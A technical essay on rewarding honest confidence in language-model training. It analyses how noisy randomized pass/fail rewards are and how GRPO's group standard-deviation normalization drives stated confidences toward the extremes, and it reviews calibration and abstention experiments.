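To see how weak the signal is, suppose that p = 0.8 and compare an honest report of 0.8 with a report of 0.9. The honest report earns only (0.1)² = 0.01 more on average. How many comparisons does it take before that gap stands out from the noise? A common standard is that the gap should be two standard errors, which requires

n = 4 × (variance of one difference) / (gap)²

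With direct scores, reports of 0.8 and 0.9 can be compared on the same answer. If the answer is right, 0.8 scores 0.03 less than 0.9 (0.96 against 0.99). If it is wrong, 0.8 scores 0.17 more (0.36 against 0.19). The variance of the difference is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.0064, so n = 256.

Now suppose each report has its own answer and its own random draw. The two variances add up to 0.1344 + 0.1411 = 0.2755, and n rises to about 11,000.

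If the two reports are for the same answer and are scored with the same random number U, most of the noise cancels. With a right answer, the rewards differ only when U is between 0.01 and 0.04, and with a wrong answer only when U is between 0.64 and 0.81. Overall, the rewards differ in 5.8% of cases, and n is about 2,300.

The combined reward makes the comparison harder. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 halves the gap to 0.005, and halving the gap quadruples n if the noise stays the same. The table gives the number of comparisons for both rewards:

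| What the two reports share | Brier, direct | Brier, random 0/1 | Combined, direct | Combined, random 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,400 | 11,000 | 37,100 | 47,700 |
| The draw | – | 10,000 | – | 45,600 |
| The answer | 256 | 4,900 | 256 | 10,900 |
| The answer and the draw | – | 2,300 | – | 4,600 |

When each report comes with its own answer, as in an ordinary rollout group, most of the noise comes from whether the answers happen to be right, so removing the random draw only lowers the number of comparisons needed for the combined reward from 47,700 to 37,100. When the reports share an answer, that noise largely disappears, and the draw raises the number needed from 256 to 10,900.

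A trainer can have the model write one answer and then several confidences that share it. The program compares those confidences only with each other and updates only the text that states them. This setup gets the full benefit of direct scores.

These numbers measure relative noise, not the minimum number of answers needed for training. An algorithm can update its parameters without being sure of a difference, and all questions with similar p contribute to the same parameters. Still, the numbers are large compared with a real training run. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, trained their smaller models for about 4,000 steps with 128 answers per step, or roughly half a million answers. Comparing 0.8 with 0.9 under the randomized combined reward would take 95,000 answers.

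Large errors are easier to detect. If p = 0.8, distinguishing a report of 0.5 from the honest report takes about 160 comparisons under the randomized Brier reward, even with separate answers and draws. Distinguishing 0.85 from 0.8 takes about 173,000. The gap in expected reward shrinks with the square of the error, so halving a small error multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 16. With direct scores on a shared answer, halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the number by only four, from 256 to 1,024. I therefore expect a randomized reward to correct gross overconfidence fairly quickly but to remove the last few percentage points of error very slowly.

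### Averaging several draws

The simplest remedy is to make K independent draws for each text and average them, which divides the added variance by K. Dash and colleagues apply the same calculation to AI judges, but warn that a judge's errors may be correlated, in which case averaging helps less. Draws from a random number generator don't have this problem.

With ten draws per report, the number of comparisons for two reports on the same answer falls from 4,900 to about 720. It approaches 256 as the number of draws grows.

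An average of ten draws can take eleven values, though, not just 0 or 1. If the training program accepts only 0 or 1, you can list the same text ten times, each with its own draw. With a fixed baseline, the average update across the copies is the same as the update from the averaged reward. The model doesn't have to write anything new, but the program will repeat the gradient computation for each copy unless it detects the duplicates.

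### Sharing one draw across a group

A trainer can also use one value of U for every text in a rollout group. Simulation researchers have long used this trick, and *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, gives the general formula. The variance of the difference between two rewards is

Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) − 2 Cov(R₁, R₂)

and a shared source of luck usually makes the covariance positive.

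Sharing U must not change the average update. The usual proof that a leave-one-out baseline is harmless, as in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), relies on the independence of the samples. With a shared U, the rewards are no longer independent, so the proof needs one more step. Fix U and all the other texts in the group. The baseline for text i is then just a number,

bᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ Rⱼ, summed over j ≠ i

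The model still writes text i without access to U or the other texts, so ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) averages to zero, and so does its product with bᵢ. This is true for every value of U, so it is also true on average over U. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) proves this result for any randomness shared within a group. The plain group mean also works, with the same harmless rescaling as before.

Sharing the draw across a group prevents equally good answers from getting different rewards by chance. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right and have a stated confidence of 0.8. With separate draws, there is a 28% chance that at least one gets a 0, and training then reinforces some of these answers over others. With a shared draw, they all get the same reward and the update is zero.

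But sharing can make the updates noisier even while it makes reward differences less noisy. Sakib gives an example with eight attempts, each equally likely to succeed or fail, and a grader that wrongly fails 10% of successes. If one random event decides whether the grader fails all the group's successes or none, the variance of the difference between two rewards falls from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the update more than doubles, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

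The Brier-based draw can have the same problem. Suppose the model has written an answer with p = 0.8 and then writes several confidences for it, each equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9. The table shows the variance of the update to the log-odds of 0.8, multiplied by 10,000, with a leave-one-out baseline:

| Confidences in the group | One shared draw | Separate draws | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
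| 2 | 72 | 152 | 8 |
| 4 | 42 | 53 | 5 |
| 8 | 37 | 25 | 4 |

In this example, sharing the draw lowers the variance in groups of up to five confidences and raises it in larger groups. It halves the variance with two confidences and increases it by half with eight. A shared U gives the two reports different rewards only 5.8% of the time, and otherwise the whole group contributes nothing, whereas eight separate draws partly average out. The direct score is far better in every case.

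Sakib also tested shared randomness in training, with a small model that used office software through tools. When the tools failed at random, sharing the failures within each group raised the final success rate by 5.1 percentage points on average and helped in all three pairs of runs, but it did not pass Sakib's preregistered test of learning speed. When the grader randomly failed correct work, which is closer to the randomized reward, sharing made no clear difference to learning. It did lower the variance of the update under that grader noise by 21% to 30%, measured at eight points in the training of the models with faulty tools. These results give some reason to try sharing, but little evidence that it speeds up learning.

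### Paying the mean

The program has to compute S, the average value of the random reward, before it can make the draw. Using S itself as the reward removes all the variance that the draw adds.

Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization. If an estimate depends on some information X and further randomness Y, replacing the estimate with its average given X doesn't change its expected value and never raises its variance. Here X is the text and the result of the check, and Y is the draw. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the technique as well established in older reinforcement learning but only beginning to appear by name in language model training.

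Zhou and colleagues, for example, sample the model's reasoning but not its answer. The reward is the probability that the model would give the reference answer after that reasoning. If only one answer counts as correct, the expected update is the same as when the answer is sampled, and they prove that the update's variance is never higher.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Zhou and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a model trained on 0-or-1 rewards, and it learned in fewer steps. Of their two smaller models, one gained 0.5 points and the other lost 0.1. They attribute the faster learning to lower variance. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variance, because the comparison models learned from an AI judge's verdicts and also had penalties for format and length.

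Using the expected reward instead of a random pass/fail draw takes no extra computation, so a trainer who can use decimal rewards should have a specific reason to randomize.

### When the draw is still worth having

The clearest reason to flip the coin is to use an algorithm built for successes and failures, such as Thompson sampling, the counting method mentioned earlier. It turns an option's s successes and f failures into a range of plausible averages, the Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. It then draws one average for each option and picks the option with the highest. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* proves that the total loss from choosing worse options grows only logarithmically with time, and the coin flip extends this guarantee to rewards between 0 and 1.

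Replacing a reward between 0 and 1 with a coin flip that has the same mean throws information away. Qin, Jun and Zhang (2023), in *Kullback-Leibler Maillard Sampling for Multi-armed Bandits with Bounded Rewards*, call this conversion folklore and note that the resulting algorithm no longer performs as well as possible in the long run when the original rewards aren't 0 or 1. For instance, if one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0.6, a few tries of each make the difference obvious. If each reward is replaced by a coin flip, it takes about 200 tries of each for the difference to reach two standard errors.

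Some methods for training language models make the same assumption. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) combines a question's current rewards with older ones, which count for less, to get a steadier estimate of how often the model succeeds. The method treats rewards as successes and failures, and the paper leaves continuous rewards for future work. A randomized binary reward would fit it as it stands. (A programmer could also try adding S to the successes and 1 − S to the failures, which gives the same average counts with less noise. Proofs that assume whole successes and failures wouldn't automatically cover that change.)

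Existing software can also be a reason to use the random draw. A company's training system might store each result as a single pass or fail, or might cap or transform rewards in ways the trainer can't inspect. The draw offers some protection against this, as it did against caps and square roots. Whether that protection is worth the noise depends on how hard the software is to change. If the change only requires replacing a true-or-false field with a decimal one, changing the software is surely better.

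The strongest argument for a 0-or-1 reward applies to settings where only a 0-or-1 outcome is ever observed. For example, a help desk might send a question to a model if the model's stated confidence is at least t, and otherwise to a person who solves a share t of such questions. The company records only whether the customer's problem was solved, and this record is a threshold reward that requires no random number generator. Honest confidence gives the highest chance of success if t varies from question to question, the model can't see it, and it has no hidden connection with whether the model is right.

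The trainer can't give the model the mean reward over all thresholds here, because nobody checks the model's answer when the person handles the question. At most, the program can replace the person's result with their known success rate t, which removes part of the noise.

### Choosing a score that rewards precision

A trainer who must keep the reward at 0 or 1 can still choose the strictly proper score that sets the probability of a 1. These scores differ in how much they reward a model for estimating its chance of being correct more precisely.

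Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study this with a biased coin. A forecaster must state the chance that tomorrow's flip lands heads. All biases are equally likely at first, and she can flip the coin as often as she likes today, but each flip subtracts c from her reward. For a language model, the flips might stand for extra reasoning about whether its answer is right, and c for a small length penalty.

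Write W(p) for the average reward of an honest forecaster, and W″(p) for its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of W changes. After n flips, one more flip is worth about p(1 − p)W″(p)/(2n²), so she stops when this falls to c, which is after about

n = √( p(1 − p) · W″(p) / (2c) )

flips. More curvature means more flips and a more precise forecast. Neyman and colleagues prove that, as flips become very cheap, her average error is proportional to

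c^(1/4) · ∫ ( p(1 − p) / W″(p) )^(1/4) dp

with the integral running from 0 to 1. They call the integral the incentivization index, and lower is better.

Keeping the reward between 0 and 1 limits the curvature of W. The slope of W at p is the reward for a right forecast minus the reward for a wrong one, so it can rise at most from −1 to 1, and the total curvature over the whole scale is at most 2. The Brier-based reward reaches this limit, with W″ = 2 everywhere. The combined reward has to keep the slope at 0 or above so that deliberately giving a wrong answer never raises the expected reward. That limits its total curvature to 1, and its W″ is 1 everywhere. By the formulas above, a forecaster rewarded this way would make 29% fewer flips, and her average error would be 19% larger.

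The logarithmic score puts more of its curvature near 0 and 1 than the Brier score does. With confidences clipped at 0.001 and the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it makes about 54% as many flips worthwhile as the Brier score at p = 0.5, but 2.7 times as many at p = 0.01. Excluding the clipped ends, its average error is about 22% larger than the Brier score's.

This order is the reverse of the one under Neyman and colleagues' rules, which allow unlimited penalties and instead require every score to give a perfect forecaster the same average reward. Under those rules, the logarithmic score's error is about 7% smaller than the Brier score's. The score that Neyman and colleagues find best for average error also has an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes, so it can't become a 0-or-1 reward without clipping.

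In this model, no scoring rule with rewards between 0 and 1 can improve much on the Brier score. Minimizing the index with total curvature fixed gives W″ proportional to (p(1 − p))^(1/5), which is nearly flat, and the average error is about 0.3% lower than with the Brier score.

The result depends on all biases being equally likely. If the trainer knows more about the bias, a single well-placed threshold can reward extra work far better than the Brier score does, and Li and colleagues show that the Brier score can then be arbitrarily far from the best. The Brier score's disadvantage grows as the extra work changes the forecast less.

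The same knowledge can reduce the noise in training. If the model's true chances mostly lie above 0.6, the program could draw its thresholds uniformly between 0.6 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. At p = 0.8, the gap in expected reward between reporting 0.8 and 0.9 then grows from 0.005 to 0.0125, and the number of comparisons needed, with separate answers and draws, falls from 47,700 to about 6,700.

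However, a model with p below 0.6 would then earn the same 0.8 on average whether it tried or answered wrong on purpose. Setting half of the thresholds to 0 makes trying worthwhile again on every question but raises the number of comparisons to about 30,000.

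## How group normalization distorts a proper reward

The case for honest confidence has rested so far on average rewards, which settle the average update only if the update is proportional to the reward. GRPO breaks that condition. It turns the rewards of a rollout group into training weights, called advantages, in three steps:

1. It computes the mean of the group's rewards.
2. It subtracts the mean from each reward.
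3. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.

As a formula, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The first two steps are the baseline, which is harmless. The third step distorts the reward because the standard deviation depends on the rewards, and therefore on whether the answer was right.

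For example, suppose a model states four confidences for the same answer: 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the program uses the Brier-based score 1 − (q − a)² directly as the reward. The advantages are:

| Stated confidence | Right, undivided | Wrong, undivided | Average, undivided | Right, divided | Wrong, divided | Average, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
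| 0.7 | −0.045 | 0.155 | −0.005 | −1.57 | 1.37 | −0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.035 | −0.165 | −0.005 | 1.22 | −1.46 | 0.68 |

The honest report of 0.8 has the highest average advantage before dividing by the standard deviation, but 0.9 has the highest afterwards. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.029 if the answer is right and 0.113 if it is wrong, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence about fourfold relative to the reward for confidence.

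### What happens in training

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested this effect on a minimal model. They sorted 10,000 made-up questions into 20 categories, gave each category its own chance of a "yes", and drew the answers at random. The model received only the category and chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Its reward was the logarithmic score, used directly as a number.

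The second test used the language model Qwen3-4B and data from real biology experiments. The model predicted whether turning down one gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. It sampled four predictions per question, and all four were scored against the same experimental result.

They compared GRPO with three methods that don't divide: GRPO without its third step, RLOO, which uses the leave-one-out baseline, and PPO, which here subtracts a learned prediction of the reward. The calibration errors (ECE) were:

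| Algorithm | Made-up questions | CRISPR experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the made-up questions, GRPO pushed the probability to 0.99 for every category with a true chance above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. Because the true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this should give an average error of about 0.24, which matches the measured error.

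The problem did not show up in accuracy. When any probability above one half was counted as a "yes", all four methods were right about 75% of the time on the made-up questions and 67% or 68% of the time on the CRISPR ones.

The CRISPR error reported for GRPO may be larger than a careful trainer would get. GRPO's validation reward started to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late step as the other methods to see what it converged to. Stopping earlier would probably have given a smaller error.

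The same problem has appeared in forecasting real events. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, 7.9% were in those two tenths.

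*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison for a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched news articles before forecasting. Its Brier score covers all possible outcomes of an event, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731. After training with the Brier score as the reward, it scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. After training with the logarithmic score, it scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. With both rewards, training with the division left the model worse than before.

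Part of the first gap came from unusable forecasts, which numbered 121 of 3,188 with the division and only 3 without it. They don't explain the second gap, because they were about equally rare in both runs. Among usable forecasts, the division did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right. It mainly made the probabilities too extreme.

### Why confidence runs to the extremes

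Bereket and Leskovec explain the overconfidence by the different weights that the two outcomes receive. Write σ₁ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards when the answer is right, and σ₀ for the same figure when it is wrong. GRPO divides the first set of rewards by σ₁ and the second by σ₀. In large groups, this has the same effect as replacing the chances p and 1 − p with numbers proportional to

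p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀

Ye and colleagues prove that the update then pushes the model toward this altered probability, which equals p only if σ₁ = σ₀.

For the direct Brier score, the two are easy to estimate once the model's reports are close together. If the reports have a small spread s around q, then σ₁ is about 2(1 − q)s and σ₀ is about 2qs. The spread s cancels, and the odds of the altered probability are

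p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

If p = 0.8 and the model honestly reports 0.8, these odds are 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 94%. Once the model reports 94%, the odds become 4 × 16 = 64, or 98.5%. The target rises with the report and stays above it until the report reaches the top of the scale. When p is below one half, both fall toward zero in the same way.

This happens with any smooth score and in groups of any size. When the reports are close together, dividing by the standard deviation turns each score into how many standard deviations the report is above or below the group's mean. A report above the mean gets a positive advantage if the answer is right and an equally large negative one if it is wrong. On average, its advantage is 2p − 1 times that number of standard deviations, which favors higher reports whenever p is above one half. Absolute error, |q − a|, creates the same incentive. The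 division removes the property that made the score proper, which is that the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the stated confidence.

A model whose reports are spread evenly over the whole scale doesn't have this problem at first, because σ₁ and σ₀ start out equal. Bereket and Leskovec show that the bias appears when the reports concentrate and grows as they become more extreme. Ye and colleagues note that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, though in their runs it made forecasts too sharp.

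### What GRPO maximizes when rewards are 0 or 1

A random draw changes the picture, because 0-or-1 rewards have a standard deviation that doesn't vanish when the reports agree. If P is the chance of a reward of 1 on a question, the standard deviation is √(P(1 − P)). In a large group, GRPO's average update is therefore

∇P / √(P(1 − P)) = ∇ [2 arcsin √P]

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) concludes that GRPO approximately maximizes the arcsine of the square root of the success rate P, averaged over questions. This function rises with P, so the behavior with the highest success rate is still the best on any single question.

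Davis and Recht's argument also applies to a randomized binary reward, provided that each answer in the group is checked separately and gets its own random draw. P is then the overall probability of a reward of 1, including the randomness of the draw. Whatever maximizes P also maximizes its arcsine transform, so q = p remains the best report. The exact formula they give for small groups also increases with P.

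The division changes how much each question counts. A small improvement counts twice as much as it would without the division when P is 0.5, and 4.6 times as much when P is 0.05 or 0.95. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate that on the Big-Math dataset, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division, up from 13.9% without it.

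With the randomized combined reward, only easy questions get extra weight. An honest model receives a reward of 1 with probability (1 + p²)/2, which is never below one half. The weight is about 2 at p = 0.1 and 3.4 at p = 0.9. The reward already gives a weak incentive on hard questions and a strong one on easy questions, so the division widens that gap.

### When the whole group shares one result

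The argument for q = p fails when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong together. This always happens when a model forecasts a single event, and it also happens when a model gives the same answer to a question every time. Suppose a model repeats its answer to each of 100 questions that look alike to it, and is right on 80 of them. Its honest confidence is 0.8, but 80 groups contain only right answers and 20 contain only wrong ones. GRPO weights these two kinds of group differently.

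The size of the error follows from the arcsine result. Assume large groups, reports close to a single value q, and a separate draw for each report. Under the plain Brier-based draw, the chance of a 1 is q(2 − q) in a group of right answers and 1 − q² in a group of wrong ones. GRPO therefore maximizes

p · 2 arcsin √(q(2 − q)) + (1 − p) · 2 arcsin √(1 − q²)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

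p / √(q(2 − q)) = (1 − p) / √(1 − q²)

and squaring both sides gives

p²(1 − q²) = (1 − p)² q(2 − q)

At p = 0.5, the solution is the honest q = 0.5. At p = 0.6, the equation becomes 0.2q² + 0.32q − 0.36 = 0, so q is about 0.76. At p = 0.8, q is about 0.97. The errors are symmetric around 0.5, so the model would report a true chance of 20% as about 3%.

This is serious overconfidence, but not certainty. As q approaches 1, wrong answers almost always get a 0, so the rewards in those groups hardly vary. Dividing by their small standard deviation then strengthens the push toward lower confidence. Direct scores don't have this effect, because the spread of scores within a group shrinks along with the spread of the reports, whether the answers are right or wrong.

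The combined reward has a similar problem. With the same assumptions, its chances of a 1 lead to

p²(1 − q⁴) = (1 − p)² q² [2 − (1 − q)²]

A true 60% becomes about 81%, and a true 80% becomes about 97%. Low confidences also rise. For example, a true 40% becomes about 49%, whereas the plain Brier version lowers it to 24%.

The errors are much smaller in groups of the usual size. In a group of four 0-or-1 rewards that don't all tie, the standard deviation can only be 0.43 or 0.50, so dividing by it does little to the balance between right and wrong answers. With the exact weights from Davis and Recht, the reports under the plain Brier-based draw would be:

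| True chance | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 64% | 69% | 76% |
| 80% | 81% | 84% | 87% | 97% |

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves bounds on these weights, which limit the error. In a group of G answers, the weight is between 2(G − 1)/G and √(G − 1). GRPO can therefore multiply the honest odds by at most G/(2√(G − 1)), which is 1.15 for groups of four and 1.51 for groups of eight. Direct scores have no such limit. In Bereket and Leskovec's CRISPR experiment, the model became extremely overconfident even with groups of four.

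### Sharing the draw as well

If the whole group shares one result, using the same U for every report would remove the distortion. U then acts as a confidence threshold. Reports above it get a 1 if the answer is right, and reports below it get a 1 if the answer is wrong. A given threshold splits the group at the same point in both cases, so the standard deviation is the same. Only the frequency of each threshold t differs, and it is proportional to p(1 − t) for right answers and (1 − p)t for wrong ones. These are equal at t = p, so the honest report is again best, for groups of any size.

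Unfortunately, sharing the draw causes the opposite error when the answers in a group have different results. Suppose a share p of them are right and all state a confidence q above one half. The shared U makes every answer fail with probability (1 − q)², makes every answer pass with probability 1 − q², and lets only the right ones pass with the remaining probability, 2q − 1. In a large group, GRPO then maximizes

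(2q − 1) · 2 arcsin √p + (1 − q²) · π

and the best report is q = (2/π) arcsin √p. A true 80% becomes about 70%. Since a training run usually contains both kinds of group, sharing the draw is not a reliable fix.

### Subtract the mean and don't divide

The reliable fix is to leave out the third step, so the advantage is just Rᵢ − mean. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced this change for ordinary RLVR as part of the Dr. GRPO method. Ye and colleagues prove that the change preserves the direction of the average update for a proper score, even when the group shares one outcome.

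Subtracting the mean keeps q = p as the best report for both direct and randomized scores, with shared or separate results and shared or separate draws. If the updates become too small, the trainer can multiply all advantages by the same constant. The constant must not depend on the group's rewards, because that would reintroduce the distortion.

Many calibration projects already leave out the division. Damani and colleagues dropped it, following Turtel and colleagues. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also drops it, and warns that it can amplify small differences in a continuous reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found in a test on Llama-3.1-8B that leaving it out raised a score for faithful confidence by 0.06 on average.

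Dividing by the standard deviation is still common. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents it as part of the typical recipe for training with the combined Brier reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* computes separate advantages for correctness and confidence but divides each by its own standard deviation. The spread in correctness then no longer affects the scale of the confidence signal, but that scale still depends on the spread of the confidence rewards.

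Extra penalties are another reason not to divide by the group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that adding a penalty to the reward before the division changes what GRPO maximizes, because the penalty also affects the standard deviation. A penalty for long answers could therefore change how much the confidence score counts, by an amount that varies from group to group.

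Removing the division might make training less stable. After Turtel and colleagues removed it, they saw some gibberish and switching between English and Chinese, and they penalized such text. But in the Brier runs by Ye and colleagues, almost all the unusable forecasts came from the version with the division. The evidence is too thin to say that either version is more stable in general.

### Groups whose rewards all tie

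If every reward in a group is the same, every advantage is zero, with or without the division, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the probability of this for 0-or-1 rewards as P^G + (1 − P)^G. Bay and Yearick estimate that under plain pass/fail rewards, 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would have identical rewards, which suggests that groups whose answers all pass or all fail are common in ordinary math training.

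A randomized reward breaks some of these ties. In the earlier example of eight right answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 and separate draws, the rewards tie 72% of the time. If all eight are wrong, they tie only 3% of the time. Under the plain pass/fail reward, both groups would always tie. (With direct scores, they would tie here too, because the confidences are identical.)

Ties don't bias the stated confidence if the trainer only subtracts the mean, since the average update already counts tied groups as zero. But the way the program handles tied groups can introduce a bias. Bay and Yearick describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards them. Replacing them with other questions chosen at random is safe, because it scales up the whole update equally. But if the program resamples the same question until its rewards differ, it again rewards overconfidence. In the example, the group of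 right answers would count 3.6 times as much and the group of wrong answers only 1.03 times.

The program should also look for ties in the final rewards rather than in the results of the correctness check. Filtering by correctness would discard every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, even if differences in confidence could still teach the model something. Ties can also erase the signal from a random threshold when a model learns to abstain.

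## Experiments that draw the confidence threshold at random

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with random pass/fail rewards whose odds come from a proper score. Gan and colleagues used a similar method, but their reward was not 0 or 1. Antunes and colleagues describe another similar method, used to train an open model called Laya. It adds random noise to the model's forecast and then uses the numerical value of a proper score as the reward, so the randomness is in the forecast and not in the reward.

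The closest tests use random confidence thresholds, but they differ from the threshold reward described earlier. The model sees the threshold in the prompt and, without stating a confidence, decides for itself whether to answer or say "I don't know". The reward has three possible values, for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

When the prompt states the threshold, all the replies in a rollout group share it, so the reply and the check fully determine the reward. These experiments therefore test whether one model can learn to apply a different threshold for each prompt, not whether a model can learn from noisy 0-or-1 rewards.

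### Models that ignored the threshold

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on math problems with GRPO. For each problem they drew a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1. In the prompt, they told the model to answer only if it was more than t confident, and explained that it would gain 1 point for a right answer, get 0 for abstaining, and lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

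They tested the model on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, at several points in training, up to step 60. Its abstention rate hardly depended on t. At t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, it still abstained, and its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained on plain pass/fail rewards. At t = 1, where answering was never worth the risk, it still gave some wrong answers. Wrong answers became rarer during training, but not because the model had learned to follow the threshold.

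Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to "a noisy optimization landscape", in which the model struggles to learn one strategy for all thresholds. The huge penalties are unlikely to be the main cause. Their average over uniform thresholds is infinite, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of the differences in size between penalties.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also reports that separate models, each trained with one fixed penalty, did better than a single model trained on many penalties.

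### Averaging over the thresholds instead

Wu and colleagues then made the model state a confidence and replaced the sampled threshold with an average over all thresholds. With uniform thresholds, this gives the combined Brier reward. They tested the resulting models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. In the table, calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE, and lower is better for both error measures. The last column is the Brier score each model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

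| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.206 |
| Trained on pass/fail | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.231 |
| Averaged, uniform thresholds | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.239 |
| Averaged, logarithmic thresholds | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.218 |

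Before training, the model's confidences were far worse than giving the same confidence for every answer. After training with the averaged reward, they were clearly better than that, so they helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. With uniform thresholds, a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 79% after pass/fail training.

The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Training with uniform thresholds used only math problems, and it made the model less overconfident on SimpleQA, but the model remained very overconfident. It got 5.8% of the questions right, and its calibration error fell from 0.821 before training to 0.459. That is close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4.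 The model's Brier score was 0.341, whereas always stating 6% would have given about 0.055.

The third method kept the pass/fail reward unchanged. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward by minimizing squared error. Under a pass/fail reward, its prediction estimates p. The critic had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.061, but a much higher one on SimpleQA, 0.665. A trainer may not have to change the reward if they need confidence estimates only for the kind of task used in training and don't need the model to write them.

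The success of the averaged reward doesn't prove that random thresholds caused the earlier failure, because Wu and colleagues also removed the choice to abstain, put limits on the reward, and used PPO instead of GRPO for the uniform version.

### How normalization hides the threshold

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) dispute that noise caused the failure. They reproduced it and counted the distinct rewards in each rollout group. Groups with all three rewards were rare and became rarer. Groups with only one distinct reward, which teach the model nothing, came to dominate, and most of the others had two.

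In a group with two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the gap between them. Suppose a group has seven abstentions and one answer. The advantage of that answer is:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, undivided | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Wrong answer, undivided | −0.875 | −7.875 |
| Right answer, divided | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Wrong answer, divided | −2.65 | −2.65 |

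If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model should abstain at a threshold of 0.9. Before division by the group's standard deviation, the advantages for answering average −1.75, which correctly discourages answering. After division, they average 1.06, which encourages it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, that this normalization makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1 when answers are so rare that a group contains at most one. Training then favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half.

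He and colleagues therefore removed the division. That exposed the model to the full size of the penalties, so they also multiplied all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b:

- a right answer earns (1 − t)^b
- a wrong answer earns −t(1 − t)^(b−1)
- an abstention earns 0

On average, answering then earns (1 − t)^(b−1) · (p − t). This is positive exactly when p, the probability of being right, is above the threshold t, whatever the value of b. At a threshold of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −9 when b = 0, compared with 0.1 and −0.9 when b = 1. The experiments raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, to give a strong signal early and smaller, steadier updates later. They drew thresholds only up to 0.9, so no penalty exceeded 9, and set a tenth of the thresholds to 0.

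Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with this method on 30,000 math and HotpotQA questions. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the threshold, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would have got about 81%. The shortfall was much larger on the factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, where accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the threshold, even though the thresholds averaged only 45%.

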